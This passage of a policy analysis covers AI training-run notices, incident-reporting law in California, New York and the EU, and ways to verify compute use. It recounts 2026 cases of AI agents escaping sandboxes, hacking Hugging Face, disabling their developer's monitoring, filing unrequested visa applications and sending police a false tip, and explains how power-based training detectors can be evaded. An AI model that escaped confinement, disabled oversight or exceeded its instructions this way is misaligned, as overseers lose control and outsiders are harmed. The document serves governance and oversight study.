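New York could use its register to get early warning of training runs. The office can ask for additional information in the disclosure statement, and Wiley notes that the office can also make rules on further reporting. It might try to require a list of training runs planned for the next six months. A developer could object that the legislature chose to require a statement about ownership and would have mentioned training plans if it had wanted them.

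### The California bill of December 2026

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. The bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. It is still a proposal, and two local news reports describe its main provisions differently.

The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) says the bill would have leading developers publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, showing how much computing power went to safety and how much to advancing capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify the figures. The bill would also cap the share of computing power that companies devote to self-improvement and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office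 of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving companies but did not name them.

*California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), published in The San Francisco Focal the next day, reports that the office could impose the limits only if lawmakers first found that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. Such conditional limits would require lawmakers to recognise a dangerous acceleration in time, perhaps with help from the monthly reports, whereas automatic limits would bind companies from the start.

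A waiting period would make those reports much more valuable. Under California's current law, a company can use a new model for weeks before it must send the state a summary. If reports were due every 30 days and the waiting period also lasted 30 days, the state would receive at least one report before the company could use any new model to train another. If evaluators needed two weeks to verify the report, the waiting period would have to last about 44 days for officials to have checked figures before it ended.

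The cap would be harder to apply. It limits a share of computing power, so a company that doubled its total could double the amount it used for self-improvement without breaking the cap. Companies would also have to classify each use of their chips, and many uses don't fit a single category. For instance, finding the flaws in a coding agent makes it safer and also helps the developer build a better one. Verification would help detect false figures, but evaluators would still need rules for classifying ambiguous uses.

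Publication may be the most contested part of the reporting requirement, because monthly figures on how a company divides its computing power would interest rivals far more than the confidential summaries California collects now. The state could get nearly all the regulatory benefit by receiving the detailed figures privately and publishing only industry totals.

### Scheduled reports or notice after an event

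The amount of warning an authority gets depends on when the company settles its plans. The table compares a duty to notify within two weeks of that decision with a quarterly report covering the next six months, as in the Commerce proposal.

| When the company decides | Notice within two weeks | Quarterly report |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months before training | At least six and a half months before | Three to six months before |
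| Three weeks before training | At least one week before | From three weeks before to about ten weeks after training starts |
| The day training starts | Up to two weeks after | Up to three months after |

Prompt notice does better in every row if the developer treats its decision as the trigger, though the first row probably overstates the advantage. Seven months before training, a developer usually has a budget and a rough model size but no final estimate, so it could argue that it doesn't yet "know" the model will cross the threshold. A report on plans would include the run anyway. Scheduled reports therefore work best for large runs that take months to prepare, while prompt notice works better for late decisions, such as extending a run or merging two models.

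Scheduled reports involve more paperwork at first, since a company must file even when nothing has changed. But event notices increase with the number of models, whereas fifteen companies would send 60 quarterly reports a year however many models they trained. If Epoch AI's projections for 2030 are roughly right, that difference could matter to a small office.

A company can delay an event notice by putting off a formal estimate or keeping the final approval open. Fixed reporting dates make this harder. If a company reports no plans on 15 July and starts a very large training run on 1 August, officials can ask how it was using its chips in July. They only have to establish what the company planned on 15 July, rather than when it first knew the model would reach the threshold.

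Companies could still delay notice by approving a training run just after filing a report. One might approve a run on 16 July, start it on 1 September and first report it on 15 October, 44 days into training. Cluster reports would reduce this problem, because building or renting 100,000 chips takes longer than approving a run, and officials who knew of a new cluster could ask what it was for.

A better solution is to combine the two duties, so that companies report all planned runs every quarter and send an update within two weeks if their plans change. The company that approved its run on 16 July would then have to report it by 30 July, about a month before training. Disputes over what the company knew would still arise, but officials could compare the last quarterly report with what happened next.

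## Incident reports as early warning

Companies use notices and scheduled reports to tell an authority what they plan to do. An incident report describes something that has already happened, so it gives early warning only when the event is less serious than the harm the authority wants to prevent. The amount of warning therefore depends mostly on how serious an event must be before a company has to report it. California set that level so high that its law did not cover the best-known AI incident of 2026, in which an OpenAI agent hacked another company.

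### What California counts as an incident

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of SB 53, which lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
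- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, only deception by the model can count as a critical safety incident before anyone is harmed. If thieves copy a model's weights in March and someone uses the copy to injure a person in September, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only in September. A report in March would be far more useful, because the state could still warn likely targets. The threshold is even higher for harm from a catastrophic risk, a term SB 53 reserves for mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

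The deception category excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. That makes sense, because developers might run fewer of these tests if they had to report every deception they elicited. The behaviour must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. Suppose a coding agent edits its own activity log so that a monitoring program won't interrupt its task. One developer might treat this as a software fault, while another might see evidence that the model could escape control in a more dangerous setting. The state will probably hear about it only if the developer takes the more serious view.

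### Deadlines, contents and confidentiality

SB 53, as printed by the legal research site CounselStack, requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, California's emergency services office, within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours.

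The 24-hour deadline provides limited early warning because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a model seemed about to injure someone but had not yet hurt anyone or deceived its developer, neither deadline would apply. The rule is most useful when a deceptive model poses an immediate danger, or when an incident has already injured one person and threatens others.

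The report is short and gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or describe how it will prevent a repeat. It may amend the report if it learns more later, but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also file reports, which could help when the victim of an AI agent knows more about the attack than the developer does. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

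Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security. Rivals and journalists therefore can't get the reports through public records requests, but the law's incident-reporting section doesn't bar the state from using a report against the company that filed it.

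From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor, with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first report may contain very little, because it only needs to cover critical safety incidents and could leave out most of the events that alarmed California officials in 2026.

SB 53 also lets developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of California's. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that opts in can comply with state law by meeting the designated standard, but violates state law if it doesn't. California could therefore make voluntary federal guidance binding, though only on companies that opt into it.

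### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours once it takes effect in January 2027. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had the same deadline. In *California's SB 53*, the think tank Future of Privacy Forum lists SB 53's longer deadline among the changes that made it easier for developers to accept. Illinois also has incident reporting. In their Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues say SB 53 inspired the New York and Illinois frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute defends the approach that all three states share, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

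The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. It defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to fixed reporting deadlines, which start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident.

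| Law or code | Event | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York | Reportable safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days |
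| EU Code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

If a company discovered on 1 March that its model had caused a reportable cybersecurity breach, it would have to report the breach to New York by 4 March, to the EU by 6 March and to California by 16 March.

The EU also asks for much more information. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a signatory's report must cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the company's corrective actions and the root cause. The signatory must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must also look for incidents in the press, research papers and public databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report them. These searches can catch effects on outsiders that a company's own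 monitoring might miss.

The Code's cybersecurity category gives the earliest warning of any in the table, apart from California's deception category. A breach can happen long before anyone gets hurt, and the category includes a model copying its own weights out of the company's control. But the Code is voluntary, and the Act's definition depends on harm. So a provider could argue that the Act does not require it to report a breach with no serious consequences, even though the Code sets a deadline for reporting breaches.

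### The Hugging Face hack

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from an isolated testing environment (a sandbox) and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

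California did not require OpenAI to report the hack. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that state officials found it below SB 53's reporting threshold. That finding fits the law's wording. The hack is not reported to have caused any death or injury, or damage close to the $1 billion that defines a catastrophe, which left only the deception category. Escaping a sandbox defeats a developer's controls, but the state would also have had to find that the agent escaped by deceiving OpenAI and that its conduct demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

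State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. SB 1047 would have required reports of events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The Hugging Face hack would have been much more likely to meet that test.

It is harder to establish when the EU was told about the hack. Critics complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by the AI governance research group GovAI, says OpenAI did notify EU authorities but doesn't give a date. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI notified them after the public announcement. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch argues that the AI Act made the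 hack reportable but that similar incidents in future may not be.

Another OpenAI case supports Herbosch's warning. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reports that the AI Office knew about an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and was in contact with OpenAI about it, but that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report. Euractiv notes that the Act doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident has to be to require one. A company that is unsure can talk to officials informally, as OpenAI did. Informal contact may give the AI Office the information it needs, but it doesn't start the Code's deadlines for updates and a final report.

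### A warning two months earlier

The Hugging Face hack may have had a precursor. In September, the European Commission said it was investigating an incident in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) dates the incident to May, about two months before OpenAI announced the hack. A Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had sent an incident report.

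If OpenAI had discovered the May incident at once and California had required a report within 15 days, state officials would have known by mid-June that OpenAI's agents could get out of control. They could have asked how the company was isolating its tests and warned other developers to check theirs. It is impossible to say whether that would have prevented the hack, but the report would have given officials a warning from an event that apparently injured nobody.

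Early warning also depends on the company noticing the incident. Every deadline in these laws starts when the company discovers the incident or learns that its model was involved, and AI agents can act for a long time before their developer finds out. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months. If the event had been reportable in California, Anthropic would probably still have met the 15-day deadline, because nearly all of the delay came before it discovered the tip.

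Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would therefore have saved less than two weeks in a case like this, while better monitoring could have saved two months. A legislature that wants faster warning should probably set standards for detection, for example by requiring developers to review what their agents did outside the company within a fixed time after each test.

### OpenAI's request to California

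On 21 August, a month after announcing the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also links the request to the Hugging Face case.

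OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Covering models during testing addresses a weakness, since the agents that hacked Hugging Face escaped during internal testing.

However, OpenAI's definition of a serious incident was narrow, covering conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" is useful because it would include failed attempts. But an agent can do a lot of damage without stealing anything. In May and August, an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. By Hoefer's account, the State Department processed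 none of them and said its systems were never compromised, so OpenAI's definition would probably exclude the case.

### The federal definition of a control incident

In October 2026, three federal agencies (the standards agency NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency) published voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and test advanced AI agents. As Hoefer explains, the guidance uses "super intelligence control incident" for cases where an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and so undermines the safeguards that confine it to its task or keep it under human oversight. An incident can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads.

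This definition suits early warning better than California's because it depends on what the agent did rather than on who was hurt. The table applies it to four events from 2026, alongside SB 53 and OpenAI's proposed definition. OpenAI disclosed the fourth event in early October, reporting that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Except for California's own finding on the Hugging Face hack, the table's answers are judgements based on the definitions' wording.

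| Event | SB 53 | OpenAI's proposal | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hacks Hugging Face | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model files real visa applications | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Model sends police a false tip | No | No | Probably |
| Internal agents disable monitoring | Possibly | No | Yes |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone concerned about loss of control, and SB 53 covers it better than OpenAI's proposal does. Agents that suppress their developer's alerts are close to what SB 53's deception category describes. Whether OpenAI had to report them depends on whether they used deception and whether their conduct showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and reasonable people at the company could have disagreed about that.

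Under the guidance, developers should notify the federal government, preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. A few days earlier, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, had said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. No federal statute backs that demand, so a company that ignored it would risk political trouble but no set penalty.

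### The lawsuit and the questions from Brussels

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the hack. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state can use a subpoena to obtain far more than the four items in an SB 53 report, but only after it has learned from another source that there is something to investigate.

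California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to Boone, the suit calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the hack. The claims Boone describes don't depend on a missed incident report, so the state could bring them even though SB 53's reporting duty didn't apply.

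The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their summer incidents as part of the formal information requests it had begun sending in August. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the cases a first test of the EU's enforcement. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, says the office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. By 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

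The lawsuit shows how candor can expose a company to legal risk. Bonta's evidence included OpenAI's own October disclosure about its internal agents and a research report the company published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Hoefer points out that a good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would also help a prosecutor. Some lawyers will advise their clients to write less because OpenAI published more than the law required and the complaint then cited those publications against it.

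GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and frankly. A broad safe harbour could let a company escape responsibility for reckless testing by reporting it quickly. A narrower one would stop the state from using the report itself as evidence but let it prove the same facts from logs, witnesses or a subpoena. The company would then lose little by reporting, and the public would keep its right to sue over the conduct.

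### Proposals to widen the duty

By November 2026, few people involved defended SB 53's threshold as it stood. On 10 November, Singer and colleagues wrote that the state would need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as models improve, so a gap in reporting would become more harmful each year.

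Eight days later, California's Government Operations Agency released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations prepared with outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them. The state would expand incident reporting, set baseline safety standards itself, and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Senator Becker's December bill takes up another recommendation, a power to cap work on self-improving AI.

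The shutdown power would do more for early warning than a wider definition would. Under SB 53, Cal OES can review a report and pass it on, but the reporting section gives it no power to stop anything. An official who read that a model was disabling its developer's monitoring could do little except call the company. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) had already proposed a related step, in which the agency that receives incident reports would also help amend the company's security and safety procedures. The paper also proposes that providers make a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system. This would give officials a written argument for the system's safety to compare with later incidents.

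An emergency power to order shutdowns also gives companies a reason to report less. A developer that expects a warning sign to lead to a shutdown order may take longer to conclude that it has seen a warning sign. The state could reduce this problem by reserving shutdown for continuing dangers and by being more lenient with developers that have already suspended the model.

GovAI's brief is the most specific about what to report. It would extend the duty to near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not, and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It would also require independent investigations of the most serious cases, with developers sharing the lessons across the industry. The EU requires neither, even when a company files a full report. GovAI adds that developers should preserve specified data and that investigators should be able to tell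 more reliably whose agent did what. Without these measures, a company that finds an intrusion on its servers may not know which developer to contact, and that developer may never discover its own incident.

### Near misses

Near misses are useful warnings because they are much more common than disasters and often have the same causes. If one escape in a hundred leads to serious damage, an authority that hears only about damage misses the other 99 and can't tell whether escapes are becoming more frequent. The October guidance defines near misses as events that did not become control incidents but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one, and it sets up channels for reporting them voluntarily to the three agencies.

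A legislature has to decide whether incident reports should be compulsory. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries along seven dimensions. These include how far a risk must have materialised before an event counts, how the system enforces reporting, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. The first two are separate choices, so a law can require reports of serious harm and leave reports of close calls voluntary, or require reports of some close calls too.

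American aviation combines these options. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and of certain listed incidents, such as a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt. Pilots, controllers and others can also report close calls in confidence to a voluntary system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported to NASA within ten days. Compulsory reports cover a small number of serious and clearly described events. NASA's system adds a large number of mistakes and near misses, many of which no regulator would otherwise hear about.

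Aviation has many thousands of pilots who can each protect themselves by reporting, and an individual report rarely hurts an airline's business. Advanced AI, by contrast, has a few companies that compete intensely, and an embarrassing near miss could affect a company's sales, its share price or a lawsuit. Under a purely voluntary system, the most careful companies would probably report the most and so look the most dangerous. Confidential reports from individual employees would help, and SB 53 already protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks.

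A duty to report near misses is hard to enforce because the developer may be the only one who knows about them. If a safeguard stops an agent halfway out of its sandbox, there may be no victim to notice and tell someone, as there might be if the agent had broken into another company. A vague definition of a near miss makes enforcement harder, because the company can always say it foresaw no real risk.

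### Would the authority drown in reports?

The usual objection to widening the duty is that officials would receive far more reports than they could read, and would miss the important ones. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of leading AI developers, makes the related argument that people often confuse incident reporting with information sharing and incident response, and that a system built on this confusion may be too broad for anyone to act on. An authority that needs to respond within hours wants a few urgent alerts, while researchers looking for patterns want thousands of routine records and can wait for them.

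The volume of reports looks manageable if only frontier developers submit them. If 15 companies each sent four near-miss reports a week, the authority would receive 3,120 a year. At three hours each, they would take 9,360 hours, or about five full-time staff. That would be a lot for an office with no AI specialists, but it would cost very little compared with the systems the authority supervises. NASA's aviation reporting system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and is still useful, in part because nobody expects an immediate response to each one.

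The objection becomes much stronger if the duty extends to everyone who builds or runs AI agents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, give good reasons to extend it that far. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. A law limited to frontier developers would miss such an attack. SB 53, for example, only encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models. But if 200,000 operators each filed one report a year, handling them at the same three hours each would require more than 300 staff.

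Matias and Zhang call for independent incident reporting, which makes more sense here than requiring every operator to report. An independent body could collect accounts from victims, researchers and users, and pass on only the patterns that need the authorities' attention.

For frontier developers, a short compulsory list would be easier to enforce than a general duty to report near misses. It could name events that an investigator can check from logs, such as:

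- an agent reaches a system outside its authorised test environment;
- an agent disables or alters its developer's monitoring;
- someone copies a frontier model's weights without permission;
- an agent takes an official or financial action that nobody instructed it to take.

None of these requires an injury or a judgement about catastrophic risk. The first would have covered the Hugging Face hack, and the last the visa applications. Companies could report other close calls through a voluntary channel with stronger confidentiality. They could still only report events they had detected, so a company with poor monitoring would have the fewest to report.

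## How an authority can detect a missing or false notice

A developer knows what it is training, how much compute it has reserved and when its managers approved the plan, but the authority usually knows only what the developer has reported. If no notice arrives, officials can't tell whether the developer had nothing to report or chose not to send a required notice.

### Four ways to break the duty

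A company that wants to avoid giving notice, or to give it late, can:

- stay silent about a model it knows will cross the threshold;
- understate the model's compute;
- split the training among several companies, cloud accounts or supposedly separate models, so that each part stays below the threshold;
- claim that it didn't foresee the crossing.

A company that releases a model without sending a required notice mainly gains time, because Epoch AI and others estimate the compute of notable models, and the European Commission can designate a model without a notice. An understated compute estimate is harder to catch near the threshold. A company whose honest estimate is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could write 9 × 10^24 in its files, send no notice, and later point to the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows. Splitting a model's training into parts helps the company only if the authority can't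 see that the parts belong to one model.

If a developer claims that nobody foresaw the model crossing the threshold, the authority can't disprove this by measuring compute, because the measurements would be the same after an innocent forecasting error. To test the claim, the authority needs dated documents and witnesses.

Most of the technical work on checking such facts comes from research on international AI agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into checking that declarations of compute use are true and checking that there are no undeclared uses on known or hidden computing clusters. It points out that a cheat will exploit the weakest check, so a strong check in one place can't make up for a missing one elsewhere.

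| Check | What it can reveal | How early | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' reports | Compute used by each customer | At each reporting date | Usable now, if a law requires them |
| Chip and data-centre records | The most compute a company could use | Months before training | Inspections possible now, full tracking not in place |
| Power measurements | A busy site, perhaps one that is training | During training | Usable for rough checks, otherwise experimental |
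| Chip logs and recomputation | What a chip was training | During training or soon after | Design only |
| Evaluators inside the company | Plans, schedules and test results | Before training | Possible now, with access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Plans and false statements | As soon as staff know | Usable now |

Research on verifying international AI agreements usually assumes that a government is trying to deceive other governments. An authority supervising companies has an easier task, because it can demand records and punish companies that refuse. Scher and Thiergart say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of research, but that more access, such as physical inspections, can often replace missing technology.

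### Reports from cloud providers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which have to record usage to bill them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate each customer's total compute and report it twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor, supported by billing and utilisation records. The calculation is the same as in a developer's own hardware estimate.

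Suppose a customer rents 8,000 chips for 60 days, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP and pass the EU threshold on day 37. At 20%, they would stay below it, so billing records alone wouldn't show whether the customer had crossed the threshold, or whether it had trained one large model or five smaller ones.

A cloud company can learn more from how its chips behave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using data such as power consumption and network traffic. Accuracy falls when a developer spreads training across several cloud providers. A central office that received every provider's reports could add up one customer's compute, but it would still have to recognise when customers with different names were working for the same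 developer.

Reports every six months would usually arrive long after a two-week deadline. A law could give the authority earlier warning by requiring cloud companies to report large chip reservations, since developers typically book chips shortly before training. Neither kind of report would cover a developer that owns its chips.

### Chip and data-centre records

Records of who owns advanced chips cover companies that don't rent them. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because only a few firms make the chips. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and they can increasingly train a model together. Inspectors could start now by visiting known sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Checking a chip's location remotely would need hardware that is harder to tamper with.

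Chip acquisitions are among the earliest warnings available, because a company needs chips before it can train on them. Owning chips shows only what a company could do, so an authority can use compute accounting to learn how the chips were used. The company accounts for its chips' time until too little remains unexplained for a forbidden training run.

In 90 days at 40% utilisation, 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second can perform about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, their owner has to account for about 84% of that total. A company with 200,000 such chips has to account for more than 98%. A fixed threshold therefore becomes harder to verify as a company adds chips, because even a small measurement error can conceal a whole training run. Baker and colleagues similarly consider external sensors most suitable where a small undeclared share of compute doesn't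 matter much.

A register that covered only new chips would also miss much of the existing stock. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, noted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips that governments might be unable to locate or refit, and sales have grown greatly since then.

### Power use

Large training runs use a lot of electricity for weeks, and an authority can measure that use without seeing the model or its data. Companies that split a run across small sites are harder to spot. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, asks whether American utilities could still find them.

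Parshall's smallest site has 16 NVIDIA H100 chips and draws about 26 kilowatts including cooling, roughly the same as 20 American households. At 40% utilisation, a 90-day training run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 3,200 chips, or 200 such sites, not counting any efficiency lost by training across separate sites. Each site's electricity meter would show an unusually steady load because the chips run day and night. In a sample of 796 commercial buildings that used at least 50 kilowatts on average, only six had a similarly steady load.

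Utilities already find hidden users of this size. BC Hydro, British Columbia's electricity company, compared the power entering parts of its network with the power its meters recorded, and used the difference to locate cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 such sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro eventually cut the annual theft by more than 80%.

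Chips are harder to detect when they are hidden behind the meter of a larger business. Officials would have to visit plausible hosts, and Parshall finds that in many cases the number of visits would be similar to the roughly 30,000 inspections the US workplace safety regulator carries out each year. The aim is to discover the network within two years, which might be soon enough to enforce a ban but is too late for a two-week notice. A company is also unlikely to run 200 secret sites to avoid sending a short form.

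Power meters at known data centres could detect training much faster. During training, chips alternate between calculating, which uses more power, and exchanging results, which uses less. This cycle repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks the cycle even when it speeds up or slows down. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms at 1% of the sites that weren't training.

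They then tried eight ways to hide the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective, concealing training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, the disguised training needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same loss, so a run that would normally take 2 × 10^25 FLOP might take between 3.9 × 10^25 and 7.3 × 10^25.

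The power data in that study came from a simulation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used real chips, with a sensor around their power supply cables. The detector learned what permitted work looked like and flagged at least 99.9% of the observation windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When an operator alternated hidden training with declared work, the detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

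It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 1,000 sensors would send inspectors about 2,700 false alarms a day. A worse weakness is that the detector learns from recorded examples of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the sensor is recording those examples, the detector may treat training as normal and miss it from then on, with no sign of a fault.

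These detectors are useful when an operator claims to use a site only for answering users' questions. They help less with a leading AI company, which openly trains models all the time. In that case, the authority needs to know how much compute went into one model, and a power meter can't measure each model's share of a site's training.

### Logs that let an inspector recompute a run

Shavit proposes a way to link compute to a particular model. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, at random times so that the developer couldn't swap in false ones beforehand. The developer would keep a record of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would take a chip, read its fingerprints and ask for the matching record. Recomputing parts of the training would show whether the recorded run could have produced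 those weights, and the full record would give the model's total compute.

Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip. For a run that lasts a year, the number of chips they have to sample in that year is:

inspections = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Here p is the chance of catching the run, and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of it. Shavit assumes that a chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, so it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. In a company with 100,000 H100 chips, a year-long run of about 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 0.3% of the chips, so q is about 0.003. Inspectors would have to sample 771 chips for a 90% chance of catching the run. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, they would have to sample only 60, because it uses more of the company's chips.

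These figures apply only to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because evidence from before a run crosses the limit doesn't show a violation. Inspectors who wanted to catch a run as it reached 10^25 would have to set their limit at half that. They could find a run before that point by lowering the limit further and sampling continuously.

The method could also detect training runs split among companies if inspectors treated all the world's chips as one stock. Shavit estimated that finding runs of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million advanced chips would take about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. The number of inspectors would rise roughly in proportion to the number of chips, so policing the EU's threshold this way would become steadily more expensive as the stock grows.

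Nobody operates such a system. It needs chips that their owners can't secretly alter, and Baker and colleagues report that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' hardware. A developer might also fake a training record that passes the tests. Chips used for other science, such as climate modelling, don't hold model weights, and Shavit would exempt some chips until there is a reliable way to tell these uses apart.

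*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a separate device that would record a timestamped fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a cluster, so the check would not rely on the developer's chips. The developer would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. This is also still a design, and it would cover only clusters that the authority already knows about.

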